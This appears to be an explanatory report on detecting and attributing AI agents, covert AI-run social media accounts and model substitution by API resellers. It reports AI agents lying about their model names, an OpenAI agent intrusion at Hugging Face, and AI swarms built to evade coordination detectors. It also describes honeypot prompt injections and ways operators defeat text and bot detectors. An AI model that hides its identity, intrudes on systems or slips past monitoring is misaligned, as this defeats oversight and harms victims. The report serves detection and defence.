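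Unknown models are a harder problem, because a classifier trained on 13 models will tend to match a fourteenth to one of them. Lugoloobi and colleagues left each model out of training in turn and measured how well the classifier could detect that its visits came from an unknown model. They used AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Most models scored above 0.6, and GPT-5.4 reached 0.84. Seed-2.0-Lite, the easiest model to recognise when it was included in training, scored 0.38 on one shopping task, worse than guessing. An auditor should therefore report "the closest match among these 14" rather than simply name a model. The study also used only visits already known to come from agents, so in ordinary traffic, errors in detecting agents would add to the errors in identifying the model.

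### Honeypots

A honeypot is a decoy server that gets almost no human visitors, because nobody has a legitimate reason to log in to it. Its owner therefore doesn't have to pick out attackers from thousands of customers. *SoK* (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) describes honeypots ranging from simple simulations, which are safe but easy to recognise, to real systems, which are convincing but riskier to run. Most honeypot traffic comes from unsophisticated scripts, so the task is to find the few agents among them.

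Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, set up deliberately vulnerable servers to detect AI agents (Reworr and Volkov, 2024, *LLM Agent Honeypot*). The servers' responses contained hidden instructions, which a conventional script ignores but a language model may follow. The researchers then timed the replies, since a person who noticed the instructions and played along should take longer than a model. A visitor that followed the instructions counted as a potential agent, and one that also passed the timing check counted as confirmed.

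The servers in Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* project recorded 8,130,731 attacks and eight potential agents in about three months. By December 2025, the project's dashboard showed 16,629,593 interactions, with 14 potential agents and three confirmed. The base-rate problem is extreme because if only one script in a million had passed the first check by accident, there would have been about 17 false alarms, more than the number of potential agents found. The dashboard also shows that the 14 potential agents came from only seven internet addresses, three of which account for ten of them, so there may have been fewer than 14 attackers.

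The count could also be too low, because it misses any agent that ignores planted instructions, as newer models increasingly do. As a measure of the threat, it is out of date. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that spies and criminals were using ARTEX, an open-source attack framework built on language models, within weeks of its release in July 2026.

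Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, avoid planted instructions. Their decoy services make the attacker supply identifying information in order to get what it wants. One decoy offers deployment credentials, and an agent that asks for them has to go through three stages:

1. To open a connection, it must state which model it runs on. The service presents this as an ordinary technical requirement.
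2. Before it gets the credentials, it must write entries for an operations log. The researchers compare the wording with samples from known models.
3. The service leaves one of its requests unanswered and records how long the agent's software waits, because different harnesses have different time limits.

In the first stage, agents gave at least one false name in 32% of runs, usually that of a retired model. In one run, Grok 4.6 connected 123 times under 69 different spellings and gave its true name once. Discarding names on a list of common false answers and taking the first valid one that remained identified the model in 89% of runs, compared with 76% for taking the first name given. When the researchers also analyzed writing style, they picked the right model out of 15 in 90% of runs on average. When they told agents to conceal their identity, the names became much less reliable, but the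 writing still gave useful evidence.

An agent's behavior can help identify its harness. Some harnesses mask passwords that appear in a server's reply before the model reads it. Hermes Agent, for example, keeps only the first six and last four characters of a key, so an agent that later tries to log in with the shortened key gives a clue to its harness. Using several tests like this, Pasquini and colleagues identified the right harness out of four in 92% of runs. They attacked their own decoys with agents they had configured themselves, so the result doesn't show how often the method would work on real intruders, who may use a harness nobody has studied.

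Decoys can also protect the real system. Roh and colleagues had a model read a web application's source code and plan fake pages and credentials for it. Once a visitor interacted with a decoy or attacked a part of the application that the plan had marked as risky, a router sent all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application. On 40 test applications, this reduced successful attacks by Claude Opus 4.8 from 26 to five. ARTEX went from 20 successes to none, although only 31 of the 40 protected runs were valid. In about half of its protected runs, ARTEX's attack succeeded only against the copy. The router could identify which requests came from the attacker in these tests, but on the open internet an intruder could change IP address and start again as a new visitor. Agents can also learn to recognise decoys and avoid them.

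### What the victim and the provider can see

Identifying the model, even with certainty, would not tell a victim who sent the agent. The victim has a record of requests and commands. The company that serves the model (the provider) may also have the attacker's instructions, the model's replies and the account details. Pasquini and colleagues mention one campaign in which investigators identified both the model and the harness, but the investigators relied on logs and settings that the attacker had accidentally left exposed.

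In November 2025, Anthropic reported on an espionage campaign it called GTG-1002. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, and estimated that the AI had done 80% to 90% of the work. Anthropic could make that estimate because, as the provider, it had records of what the operators asked for and what the agent did. A target might have noticed logins and scans coming too fast for a person, which would point to automation but not to a particular model or government. Outsiders had no comparable records to check either the estimate or the attribution against.

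Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion in July 2026, before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. An outside inquiry later examined the agents' conduct. Hugging Face could establish from its own systems that somebody had broken in, but OpenAI made the link to an operator. Nobody had to intend the attack, so a victim who assumes a hostile state or a criminal gang is responsible may investigate the wrong suspects.

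The delay was much longer in Australia, where an agent accessed the Medicare portal in June 2026 and the government received the report in September. By then, a victim that keeps its logs for only a month or two would have no record of the access to compare with the provider's account.

Volunteers have looked for AI agent activity themselves instead of waiting for companies to report it. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), a volunteer group called Swarmchasers searched for odd names and repeated phrases that agents had used elsewhere, and found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including a school chemistry wiki. Most of the finds are small, many haven't been independently confirmed, and the group hasn't yet linked most of the sites to a company. A repeated phrase is a reasonable lead, but a person can copy it, and it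 may not identify the operator because two operators can use the same model.

A victim should save the full logs, with exact times and addresses, and ask the likely AI providers to search their accounts for matching activity. A match between two independently made sets of records is much stronger evidence than a resemblance in style. Matching records won't work if the attacker runs an open-weight model on its own computers, because no provider has a record of the session.

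### Signed identities

A site wouldn't need to ask a provider about an agent that proved who operated it. Web Bot Auth, an emerging scheme, lets agents do this with digital signatures. The operator keeps a private key and publishes a matching public one. The agent signs part of each request with the private key, and the site checks the signature against the public key. Unlike a user agent string, which anyone can copy, the signature can't be forged without the private key. A valid signature identifies the operator responsible for the request, but it doesn't identify the customer who gave the instructions or show whether they were harmless.

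The scheme is voluntary, so a missing signature doesn't rule out an agent. ChatGPT Agent was the only agent Fayolle and colleagues reported as identifying itself with signature headers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, an academic survey of 30 widely used agents, found that most had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI.

Operators will also have a reason not to sign if sites treat agents that identify themselves worse than agents that pass for people. In Fayolle and colleagues' tests, ChatGPT Agent got stuck at Turnstile, one of Cloudflare's checks for human visitors, while OpenClaw passed every check. The researchers suspected that something in ChatGPT Agent's headers caused the delay, but did not establish that it was the signature.

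## Detecting covert AI accounts on social media

Someone investigating a suspicious account on X or Telegram usually sees only its posts, their times and a public profile, without the network address and keystrokes that a website's owner can record from a visitor. From these, the investigator may want to show that a machine wrote the posts, that software runs the account, or that a particular government is behind it. Evidence for one of these conclusions can be weak evidence for the others.

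OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, who generated seven tweets from one prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each on a different account. It knew from its records that its model had written the tweets, but it could not confirm how they reached the accounts, so people may have pasted them in by hand. OpenAI judged that at least some of the ChatGPT users involved were probably in Russia, which does not show that the Russian state employed them.

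### The text of the posts

Outsiders don't have the provider's records, so they have to judge an account by the wording of its posts. Some detectors need no training and use language models to measure how predictable a text is, since machine writing tends to use more predictable words than human writing. Others are classifiers trained on examples of both.

In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026), Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues tested both kinds on deliberate imitations. They collected 73,521 real messages in 17 languages from Reddit and Telegram. Two open-weight models wrote a substitute for each message at the same point in the discussion, using a description of the author and sometimes examples of the author's earlier conversations.

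The detectors that needed no training had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.68, not far above guessing. The best classifier trained on the imitations reached 0.97. But on posts by real AI bots on Twitter, which none of the classifiers had seen in training, the best AUROC was 0.72. Averaging the classifier's scores across all of an account's posts raised the AUROC to 0.99, and 20 posts per account were enough for about 0.97. Detection from text is therefore much more reliable for accounts than for single posts. The 0.99 is probably too optimistic for current bots, because the Twitter bots were older and their own posts had revealed that they were bots.

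Short posts are harder to classify. The best classifier scored 0.99 on messages of more than 150 characters and 0.92 on those under 50. It also did worse on Chinese (0.73) and slightly worse on text from the larger of the two models.

An attacker can make detection harder by fine-tuning a model and keeping it private. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, generated 505,159 posts on 11 controversial topics and found that detectors worked when their builders knew the generating model and had access to it, but did far worse when the attacker kept a fine-tuned model secret. Some operators edit the text instead. One ChatGPT user whom OpenAI banned had asked for articles without em dashes, and a Ghanaian news site published one of the articles after somebody had deleted the dashes, leaving garbled sentences.

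Detectors also mislabel human writing as AI-generated. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) cites one study in which a detector flagged up to 8% of genuine research abstracts, and another which found that false positives fall disproportionately on non-native English speakers. This is a particular problem in investigations of foreign influence, because investigators also treat awkward English as a clue that an account is lying about its nationality. An immigrant's second-language English could therefore lead investigators to conclude wrongly both that the account is run by AI and that its stated nationality is false.

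### Behaviour over time

Older bot detectors looked for accounts that posted very often or on a regular schedule, or that had unusual patterns of connections. Newer ones also examine the order of an account's actions, because simple bots tend to repeat the same short sequences. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) combined this kind of evidence with the text of the posts and reported a peak accuracy of 98.46% on bots driven by language models.

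Scores like this can be misleading. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that standard tests inflate performance by choosing the genuine users at random. Many ordinary users post little, so a detector can do well just by recognising busy accounts. The paper recommends comparing bots with genuine users who post just as often, and testing detectors on later events and different platforms from those in their training data. As with web traffic, even a detector with 98% accuracy would raise mostly false alarms if only 1% of accounts were bots.

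Operators can also change the behavior that detectors look for. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) cites findings that coordinated accounts adjust their posting intervals and imitate the language of genuine communities. The paper instead looks for changes in an account's behavior, but a genuine account may also change, for instance when its owner hires someone to run it.

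Automation doesn't show who wrote the text, either. A newspaper's account may post every headline automatically, although journalists wrote them all.

### The Zurich experiment

While studying whether AI could change people's minds, researchers at the University of Zurich inadvertently tested whether a real forum would notice AI-written comments. They posted on r/changemyview, a Reddit community with 3.8 million members who invite others to argue against their opinions. Their accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, some in the character of a sexual assault survivor or a domestic violence counsellor, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. The project ran from November 2024 to March 2025, according to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*.

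The moderators learned of the experiment when the researchers told them, as Ho (2025) reported, and they alerted the forum in April 2025. Reddit had not known about it either. Its spam filters had shadowbanned 21 of the researchers' 34 accounts, hiding their posts from other users, according to Administrata's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. The other 13 escaped the filters. A spam filter can catch a new account simply for posting too much, so the bans don't show that Reddit recognised the writing as a machine's.

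Reddit then banned every account involved, announced formal legal demands against the university and the research team, and promised better detection, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The case is good evidence that machine-written text can pass as human in a closely moderated forum, but weaker evidence about accounts that run without human help, because the researchers reviewed the comments before posting them.

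### Building a coordination network

Accounts that look human one at a time may still look suspicious as a group. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, tested ways of finding such groups on 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the conflicts in Gaza and Iran. For most kinds of evidence, the method has four steps:

1. Define a match. Two channels might match each time they post the same link within an hour.
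2. For each pair of channels, count the matches, c.
3. Divide c by √(n₁ × n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of original posts by the two channels. The result is the strength of the tie between them.
4. Add up each channel's five strongest ties. The channels with the highest totals are the most suspicious.

Dividing matches by post count stops large news channels from dominating the list. Two agencies with 10,000 posts each and 300 matches have a tie of 0.03, while two small channels with 100 posts each and 30 matches have a tie of 0.30. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis skipped this step, large genuine channels ranked above the fake ones.

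The researchers invented campaigns of five to 20 channels and inserted them into the real data so they would know exactly which channels were fake. A language model wrote the campaign messages and, as cover, ten ordinary posts per channel per day. The scores below are AUROCs.

| Evidence | What counts as a match | Where it worked | What defeated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Same text within an hour | Copied posts: perfect | Rewording: 0.36–0.53 |
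| Links | Same link within an hour | Shared links: perfect | Leaving out the link: no use |
| Timing | Posting in the same two-minute slots unusually often | Posts within five minutes: 0.95–0.97 | Spreading posts over six hours: 0.42–0.54 |
| Similar words | Nearly the same words within six hours | Reworded stories about a named organisation: 0.86–0.93 | Vague rumours: 0.74–0.80; only five channels: 0.63 |
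| Similar meaning | Nearly the same meaning within six hours, in English or Russian | Four campaign posts a day: 1.00 | One vague post a day: 0.87–0.94 |

An operator can reword posts, stagger them and leave out links with almost no effort. Comparing the posts' meanings still caught every campaign that posted four times a day, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. The slower campaigns were much harder to find than one would expect from their scores. An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one campaign channel.

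A threshold low enough to catch eight of the ten channels in the hardest campaign would also have flagged 16.6% of the genuine channels. With all 195 genuine channels active, that is about 32 false alarms, so only one flagged channel in five would have belonged to the campaign. This detector wrongly flagged 27% of channels aligned with Iran and no Israeli ones. The word-based detector wrongly flagged five of the eight Israeli channels during the June 2025 war. Channels that relay the same news agencies or echo each other resemble a campaign, whatever their politics. An auditor should therefore check the false positive rate for each political group before publishing a list of suspects.

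A coordination network also can't show intent. Activists post together openly, and *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cites evidence that AI agents can reproduce the coordination patterns of real information campaigns without direct human control.

### The argument about AI swarms

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in 2026, that much less recognisable groups are coming. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared aim in different words, adapt to people's reactions, work across platforms and need little supervision. Coordination analysis looks for similarities that would be unlikely among independent accounts, and a swarm whose members differ in style, timing and vocabulary has fewer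 of these. The slow Telegram campaigns support this part of the argument, although they followed a fixed plan and never adapted.

Schroeder and colleagues argue that thousands of apparently independent accounts could shift opinion even if no single post persuaded anybody, because people judge a view partly by how many others seem to hold it. They also expect swarms to harass critics and to fill the web with text that later models will train on. They say these harms depend on how platforms are designed and governed.

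How much covert AI accounts matter depends largely on whether they reach anyone. In Russia's 2016 Twitter operation, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this partly to the cost and slowness of human labour, which AI would remove. But the operation may have been limited by its audience rather than its labour. Of the six Rybar tweets on X, one from an account with over 600,000 followers got more than 150,000 views, while one from an account with 827 followers got 57. Schroeder and colleagues expect AI swarms to win followers by joining communities and staying in them for a long time. The Rybar case doesn't test that, because a person was prompting the model.

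They also propose testing detectors against simulated swarms. Antonakaki and Ioannidis found a problem with this when they built a simulated Telegram with AI-run channels. Comparing meanings had worked perfectly on the same kind of campaign in real data, but it scored only about 0.6 in the simulation. This was mainly because the simulation's ordinary channels resembled each other about 40 times more strongly than real ones did. Real platforms could develop the same problem if many genuine users let AI write their posts.

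### Confirmed operations and their reach

OpenAI rates the operations it finds on the Breakout Scale, from 1 to 6. According to OpenAI and Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*, a campaign that stays in one community or on one platform scores 1, one that reaches mainstream media scores 4, and one that provokes a policy response or violence scores 6. None of the five operations OpenAI reported in May 2024 scored above 2. The 2026 ratings below come from OpenAI's February report and, for its later reports, from coverage by CyberScoop, Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* and Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations*.

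| Reported in 2026 | Operation | Rating | Observed reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Posts from the Rybar network | High 3 | From 57 to over 150,000 views in one batch |
| February | Pro-Russian articles under a fake byline | Low 4 | Published by African news sites; little impact on social media |
| June | Two campaigns from China on US technology policy | 1 and 2 | Little or no genuine engagement |
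| August | A supposed think tank run from Russia | Low 3 | Few views for most posts; some Telegram channels had 10,000–20,000 subscribers |
| October | Fake journalists from Iran | 4 for articles, 2 for comments | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets |
| October | A false research centre run from Russia | 5 | Public comment by politicians in several countries |

The highest-rated operations depended on deceiving institutions. In the October case, Russian operatives said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Polish news report on one event led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest barring Bandera's supporters from entry, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The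 operatives used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, so a detector of AI accounts would have missed the deception of the schools.

These ratings cover only operations that used OpenAI's models and that OpenAI caught, so they can't show how common or effective such campaigns are. The operators' own reports are unreliable too, since the Russian group asked ChatGPT to find incidents it could claim credit for, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. OpenAI also has an interest here, since, as CyberScoop points out, one of the Chinese campaigns criticised data centres, which OpenAI is trying to finance.

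### Attributing an operation to a state

The evidence for each conclusion is in different hands:

| Conclusion | Evidence needed | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| A machine wrote the text | Many posts from the account or, better, a record of a model generating them | Anyone can collect public posts; the AI provider has the record |
| Software runs the account | Login, device and posting records that show actions without a person | The platform, and the operator |
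| A named state is behind it | Proof of who gave the orders or paid, such as contracts, internal messages or payment records | The operator and the state; sometimes providers, banks, intelligence agencies or leakers |

Language and working hours can suggest where operators are. According to *OpenAI shuts down Russia-linked ChatGPT accounts over ‘covert influence campaign’* (Avcıoğlu, 2026), the Russians behind the supposed think tank asked ChatGPT, in Russian, to remove signs that they were Russian speakers. Prompts are better evidence than posts because operators don't write them for the public, but a prompt in Russian doesn't identify the operator's employer.

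OpenAI had stronger evidence against a user it linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the report named a hashtag. OpenAI found that hashtag in posts on several platforms from late October 2025, when the campaign was under way according to the report. The match connects the private report to public activity. But only OpenAI has the account records that connect the user to the police, so outsiders can't check that connection, just as they can't check Anthropic's attribution of GTG-1002.

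An attribution should go no further than its evidence. OpenAI traced October's operations to Russia and Iran without naming who ultimately ran them, though it thought the Iranian one looked like the work of a commercial contractor. It attributed the data centre campaign to a private Chinese company that probably worked for provincial governments, according to CNA's *China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to help create fake Facebook personas, avoid detection*. An outsider who can see only public posts can usually say only that certain accounts behave alike and that their text resembles a model's.

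Leaked documents can supply some of the missing evidence. In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University revealed internal papers from GoLaxy, a Beijing company founded by an institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. GoLaxy publicly offers data collection and public opinion analysis, but in the papers it claims that its "Smart Propaganda System" can reshape opinion on behalf of the Chinese government, according to the New York Times text in the AI Incident Database. The researchers say the company has profiled at least 117 sitting members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other Americans (DiMolfetta, *Researchers detail new ‘gray zone conflict’ in AI-driven Chinese propaganda*). They also say it has run campaigns against Hong Kong and Taiwan.

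The papers are good evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to sell and whom it was studying, but weaker evidence that the system works as described, because a company promoting a product has a reason to exaggerate. A profile of a lawmaker doesn't show that a fake account ever approached that person. The evidence linking GoLaxy to the state is also incomplete. Benson (2026), in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, writes that the firm "claims to have worked for" Chinese intelligence and the military, and Defense One (2025) found no public confirmation of direct government control. Investigators could test GoLaxy's claims as OpenAI tested the status report, by searching platforms for accounts, slogans or dates that appear in the papers.

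## Identifying the model behind a service

An auditor who can query a service can compare its answers with those of the model the provider says it uses. This is better evidence than the clicks or commands that may be all an auditor can see when watching an unknown agent.

The label may be wrong for several reasons. A host can compress a model by storing its weights at lower precision (quantization), which makes it cheaper to run but sometimes less capable. It can serve an old version or a smaller relative, or send only some requests to a substitute (mixed routing), so that most replies still come from the advertised model. Resellers, who buy access to models and sell it on, can save a lot by substituting cheaper models. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied 16 models priced from $0.05 to $5.00 per million input tokens (words or pieces of words). A reseller that charged for the most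 expensive and served the cheapest would cut its input costs by 99%.

### A test with one question

Suppose a reseller offers a model that the auditor can also access directly from its developer. The auditor asks each service for a random number between 1 and 10 200 times, each time in a new conversation. The developer's service answers "7" 120 times (60%), and the reseller's service answers "7" 90 times (45%).

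With an average rate of 52.5%, the formula from the bank audit gives a standard error for the gap of √(2 × 0.525 × 0.475/200), or about 0.05. The observed gap of 0.15 is three standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about three times in 1,000.

This is strong evidence that the two services answer the question differently, but it doesn't show why. The reseller may be using a cheaper model, or the real model with a different temperature or an added instruction. The test could also miss a substitute that outputs "7" as often as the real model does.

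### Model equality testing

Counting identical answers doesn't work for longer replies, because a model may never write the same paragraph twice. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measured how similar the replies are instead. The auditor sends a set of prompts, several times each, to the endpoint and to a trusted copy of the model, such as the published weights running on the auditor's own computer. The distance between the two sets of replies is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

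MMD(P, Q) = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2 × E[k(p, q)]

P is the trusted copy and Q is the endpoint. E is an average, and k is a similarity score for two replies to the same prompt.

- E[k(p, p′)] is the average similarity between two replies from the trusted copy.
- E[k(q, q′)] is the average similarity between two replies from the endpoint.
- E[k(p, q)] is the average similarity between one reply from each. The formula subtracts it twice to balance the other two terms.

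If both sources run the same model, replies from different sources are as similar as replies from the same source, so the terms cancel out and the distance is zero. If the models differ, replies from different sources are usually less similar, and the distance is above zero. Gao and colleagues' preferred similarity measure, k, counts the positions at which two replies have the same token or character.

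In the example with random numbers, suppose that every answer other than "7" was "3", and let k be 1 when two answers match and 0 otherwise. If the observed shares are the true rates, two of the developer's answers match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Two of the reseller's answers match with probability 0.505, and an answer from the developer matches one from the reseller with probability 0.49. The distance is 0.52 + 0.505 − 2 × 0.49 = 0.045.

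To find out whether that is more than chance would produce, the auditor shuffles the labels:

1. Pool all 400 answers and randomly label 200 of them "developer" and 200 "reseller".
2. Calculate the distance between the two random groups.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times. The labels now mean nothing, so the results show what distances arise by chance.
4. Set the threshold at the distance that only 5% of the shuffles exceed.

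Only about four shuffles in 1,000 would produce a gap as large as the real one, so this endpoint would fail.

In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, the test detected compressed or watermarked versions of a model a median of 77% of the time. It detected every swap between models from different families, but only about three quarters of swaps between some closely related models, such as Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B.

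In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that served Meta's Llama models. Eleven (35%) differed from the weights Meta had published, some by as much as a different model would have. Each audit cost less than $1. The result doesn't describe what those companies serve today, or show that any of them swapped models, since compression or a wrongly applied setting could have caused the differences. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

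### Newer methods

**With the model's weights.** Model equality testing needs repeated replies from the endpoint to each prompt. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one. For each prompt, the auditor also generates many replies on a local copy of the model. They score every reply, including the endpoint's, by how far down the local model's list of likely next tokens each of its tokens appears. The endpoint's reply is then ranked by the share of local replies it outscores, so a reply that scores higher than 97 of 100 has a rank of 0.97. Over many prompts, ranks from the genuine model spread evenly between 0 and 1, while those from a substitute tend to bunch together.

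Mixed routing is harder to detect because if one reply in ten comes from a substitute, the batch as a whole looks almost normal. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, therefore look for individual replies that the claimed model would have been unlikely to write. The auditor uses a local copy of that model to score how surprising each reply is, in standard deviations from what is typical for the model. To allow for hosts that use different settings, they then choose the temperature at which the batch's scores centre on zero. Finally, they count the replies that still score more than three standard deviations above zero. In the main tests, an endpoint failed if it had more than five to eight of these in 200 replies, with the exact limit depending on the model and type of request.

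**With only the official service.** Nobody outside the developer has the weights of a closed model, so the auditor must use the developer's service as the reference. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) compares models by their one-word answers. Asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Claude Sonnet 5 most often answered 47 and Llama 3.3 most often answered 53, while Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. Bruckner collected answers to ten such tasks in four languages from 165 models for $34.44.

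Fang and colleagues use obscure facts. Most models know common facts, and no model answers consistently about the most obscure ones. In between are questions that one model answers the same way each time while others often answer differently. A wrong answer is as useful as a right one if the model keeps repeating it. The method has three stages:

1. Ask the official model for little-known facts with numerical answers. Ask about each again with different instructions and settings, and keep the questions whose answers stay the same.
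2. Ask the official model the remaining questions once more and count how often it contradicts its earlier answers. Calculate the highest rate of contradiction that is plausible at 99% confidence.
3. Ask the endpoint the same questions. It fails if its answers differ from the official ones significantly more often than that rate.

Some methods start without a claimed model and look for the closest match in a library of known models. LLMmap, as Parikh describes it, sends eight specially written questions and uses a trained classifier to choose among 42 model versions. Parikh's own method asks everyday questions such as "Name a smell" and picks the model most likely to have given those answers. With forty answers, it identified the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of cases. In *One Sequence Is Enough*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) identified the right model out of 51 in 92.7% of cases from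 a single reply, a list of 294 integers. Like the classifier that identified agents' models from their clicks, all three methods can name only models in their library.

The results in this table come from each method's own developers.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Cost of one audit | What it detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | A trusted copy to sample | About 250 replies; under $1 | 77% of compressed or watermarked versions |
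| LLMmap | Answers from known models and a trained classifier | Eight requests | The right version out of 42, over 95% of the time |
| Rank-based uniformity test | The model's weights | One request per prompt, plus many local replies | More substitutions than model equality testing on the same budget |
| Single-token answers | Answers from a trusted service | 240 one-word replies; at most a few cents | Substitutes, with 9.5% missed and 9.5% of genuine models flagged |
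| Knowledge-boundary questions | The official service | $0.24 for Claude Opus 4.6, $0.67 for GPT-6 Astra, plus set-up | All 155 substitutions by a model of similar or lower price |
| API-TAIL | The model's weights and a graphics processor | 200 requests; under $0.16, plus 2–8 minutes of computing | 10% substitution, at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings |

When the substitute was the previous Qwen release from the developer's own platform, API-TAIL detected at most 7% of substitutions in long replies, even with 400 requests. Its tests also used artificial mixtures, which Mei and colleagues made by combining real replies from substitutes with replies they had generated locally. Knowledge-boundary questions can detect mixed routing too, but only when substitutes answer a larger share of requests. In simulations, two rounds of questions reached 95% detection when cheap substitutes answered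 between 15% and 34% of requests, depending on the models.

### When an honest service fails

Honest hosts may turn a model's reasoning on or off, set different temperatures, discourage repeated words or add their own instructions, all of which can change the answers. Fang and colleagues tested five models under six set-ups that varied the added roles, temperatures and retrieved documents. Model equality testing wrongly flagged the genuine model in 29 of 30 trials, and LLMmap did so in 19. Fang and colleagues' own method, which uses knowledge-boundary questions, raised no false alarms and found all 60 substitutions. They had kept only questions whose answers stayed the same when the settings changed.

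Making a test more tolerant can cause it to miss real substitutions. Mei and colleagues recalibrated model equality testing and the rank-based test to accept a range of honest settings. With 200 requests, neither test then detected any of the 10% substitutions in the main comparison. Even API-TAIL depends on which settings its users think to allow. Without an allowance for word-repetition penalties, it would have flagged the developer's own Qwen endpoint in 27% of audits with short replies. It flagged another host, which openly adds its own instructions, in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones.

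A change of settings can make a service look as if it is running a specific different model. One endpoint sold as Kimi K2.5 gave answers closest to those of Kimi K2, the model's predecessor. When Parikh turned off reasoning at other hosts of Kimi K2.5, all three that gave usable answers also looked like Kimi K2. Parikh therefore classified the mismatch as a probable difference in settings.

Hidden instructions are common and sometimes show up in the number of tokens billed. When Parikh asked Grok 4.7 for the date, the bill was for 1,247 input tokens, compared with 12 for the same question on GPT-4o. Parikh used both models through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, so either the developer or OpenRouter could have added the extra text.

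If substitution is rare, most alarms can be false, as with agents in web traffic. If 5% of endpoints served the wrong model, only about one in three alarms from the 240-reply version of Bruckner's test would be correct. Fang and colleagues' tests produced no false alarms in 16 initial trials or in 28 later trials on more models. Even if all 44 trials were independent, the actual false alarm rate could still be almost 7%. An auditor should report a failed test as a difference from the reference, then match the settings, repeat the test and ask the host for an explanation before alleging substitution.

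### Resellers

Fang and colleagues tested 28 endpoints on six reseller platforms and found seven inconsistent with the official models. Six of the seven claimed to be Claude models. Two were close to the threshold. Their answers differed from the official model's on 8.2% and 9.0% of questions, compared with 4.3% when the official Claude Opus 4.6 answered the same questions again. The clearest case, also sold as Opus 4.6, differed on 47.9%. At the 5% significance level, 28 honest endpoints should produce at most 1.4 false alarms on average, so chance is unlikely to explain all seven. The researchers did not establish the causes.

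Price is a further clue. Seven platforms sold Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price. The cheaper version failed on five of them, and the more expensive version failed on one. This is consistent with resellers saving money on the cheaper version, but they could do that by changing either the settings or the model.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) combined LLMmap with model equality testing. Both methods detected deviations in one reseller's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini. The paper warns that passing model equality testing doesn't certify an endpoint, because the test covers only the replies in the sample.

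The case against the endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick but serving Gemma 4 is stronger because Parikh had three kinds of evidence. The endpoint's one-word answers were far closer to Gemma's. When asked its name, the model answered Gemma 4 in two of three attempts. The token counts were the strongest evidence, because the endpoint billed three test messages at 20, 43 and 24 tokens, exactly as Gemma 4's own hosts did, whereas other Maverick hosts billed 15, 40 and 21. The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official release but did not address the token counts. OpenRouter reproduced the counts, and five days later the endpoint was no longer listed.

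### Why token counts failed as a family test

Token counts are useful evidence because each model's tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, divides words in its own way. Chen (2026), in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, tested whether counts could also support the broader claim that two models belong to the same family. Chen sent the same 30 texts to both models in a pair and calculated the difference between their token counts for each text. The pair's score was the share of texts with the most common difference. If one service added the same hidden instruction to every message, all the differences would shift equally, so the score would not change.

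On 12 pairs of models, the score perfectly separated related pairs from unrelated ones, and Chen fixed the threshold at 0.725. Chen then tested the method on 12 new pairs, but only six returned enough data for a verdict. The others ran into rate limits or data-policy restrictions, or their replies lacked token counts. Among the six, the method correctly classified both unrelated pairs but only two of the four related pairs, a sensitivity of 50%. With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 15% to 85%.

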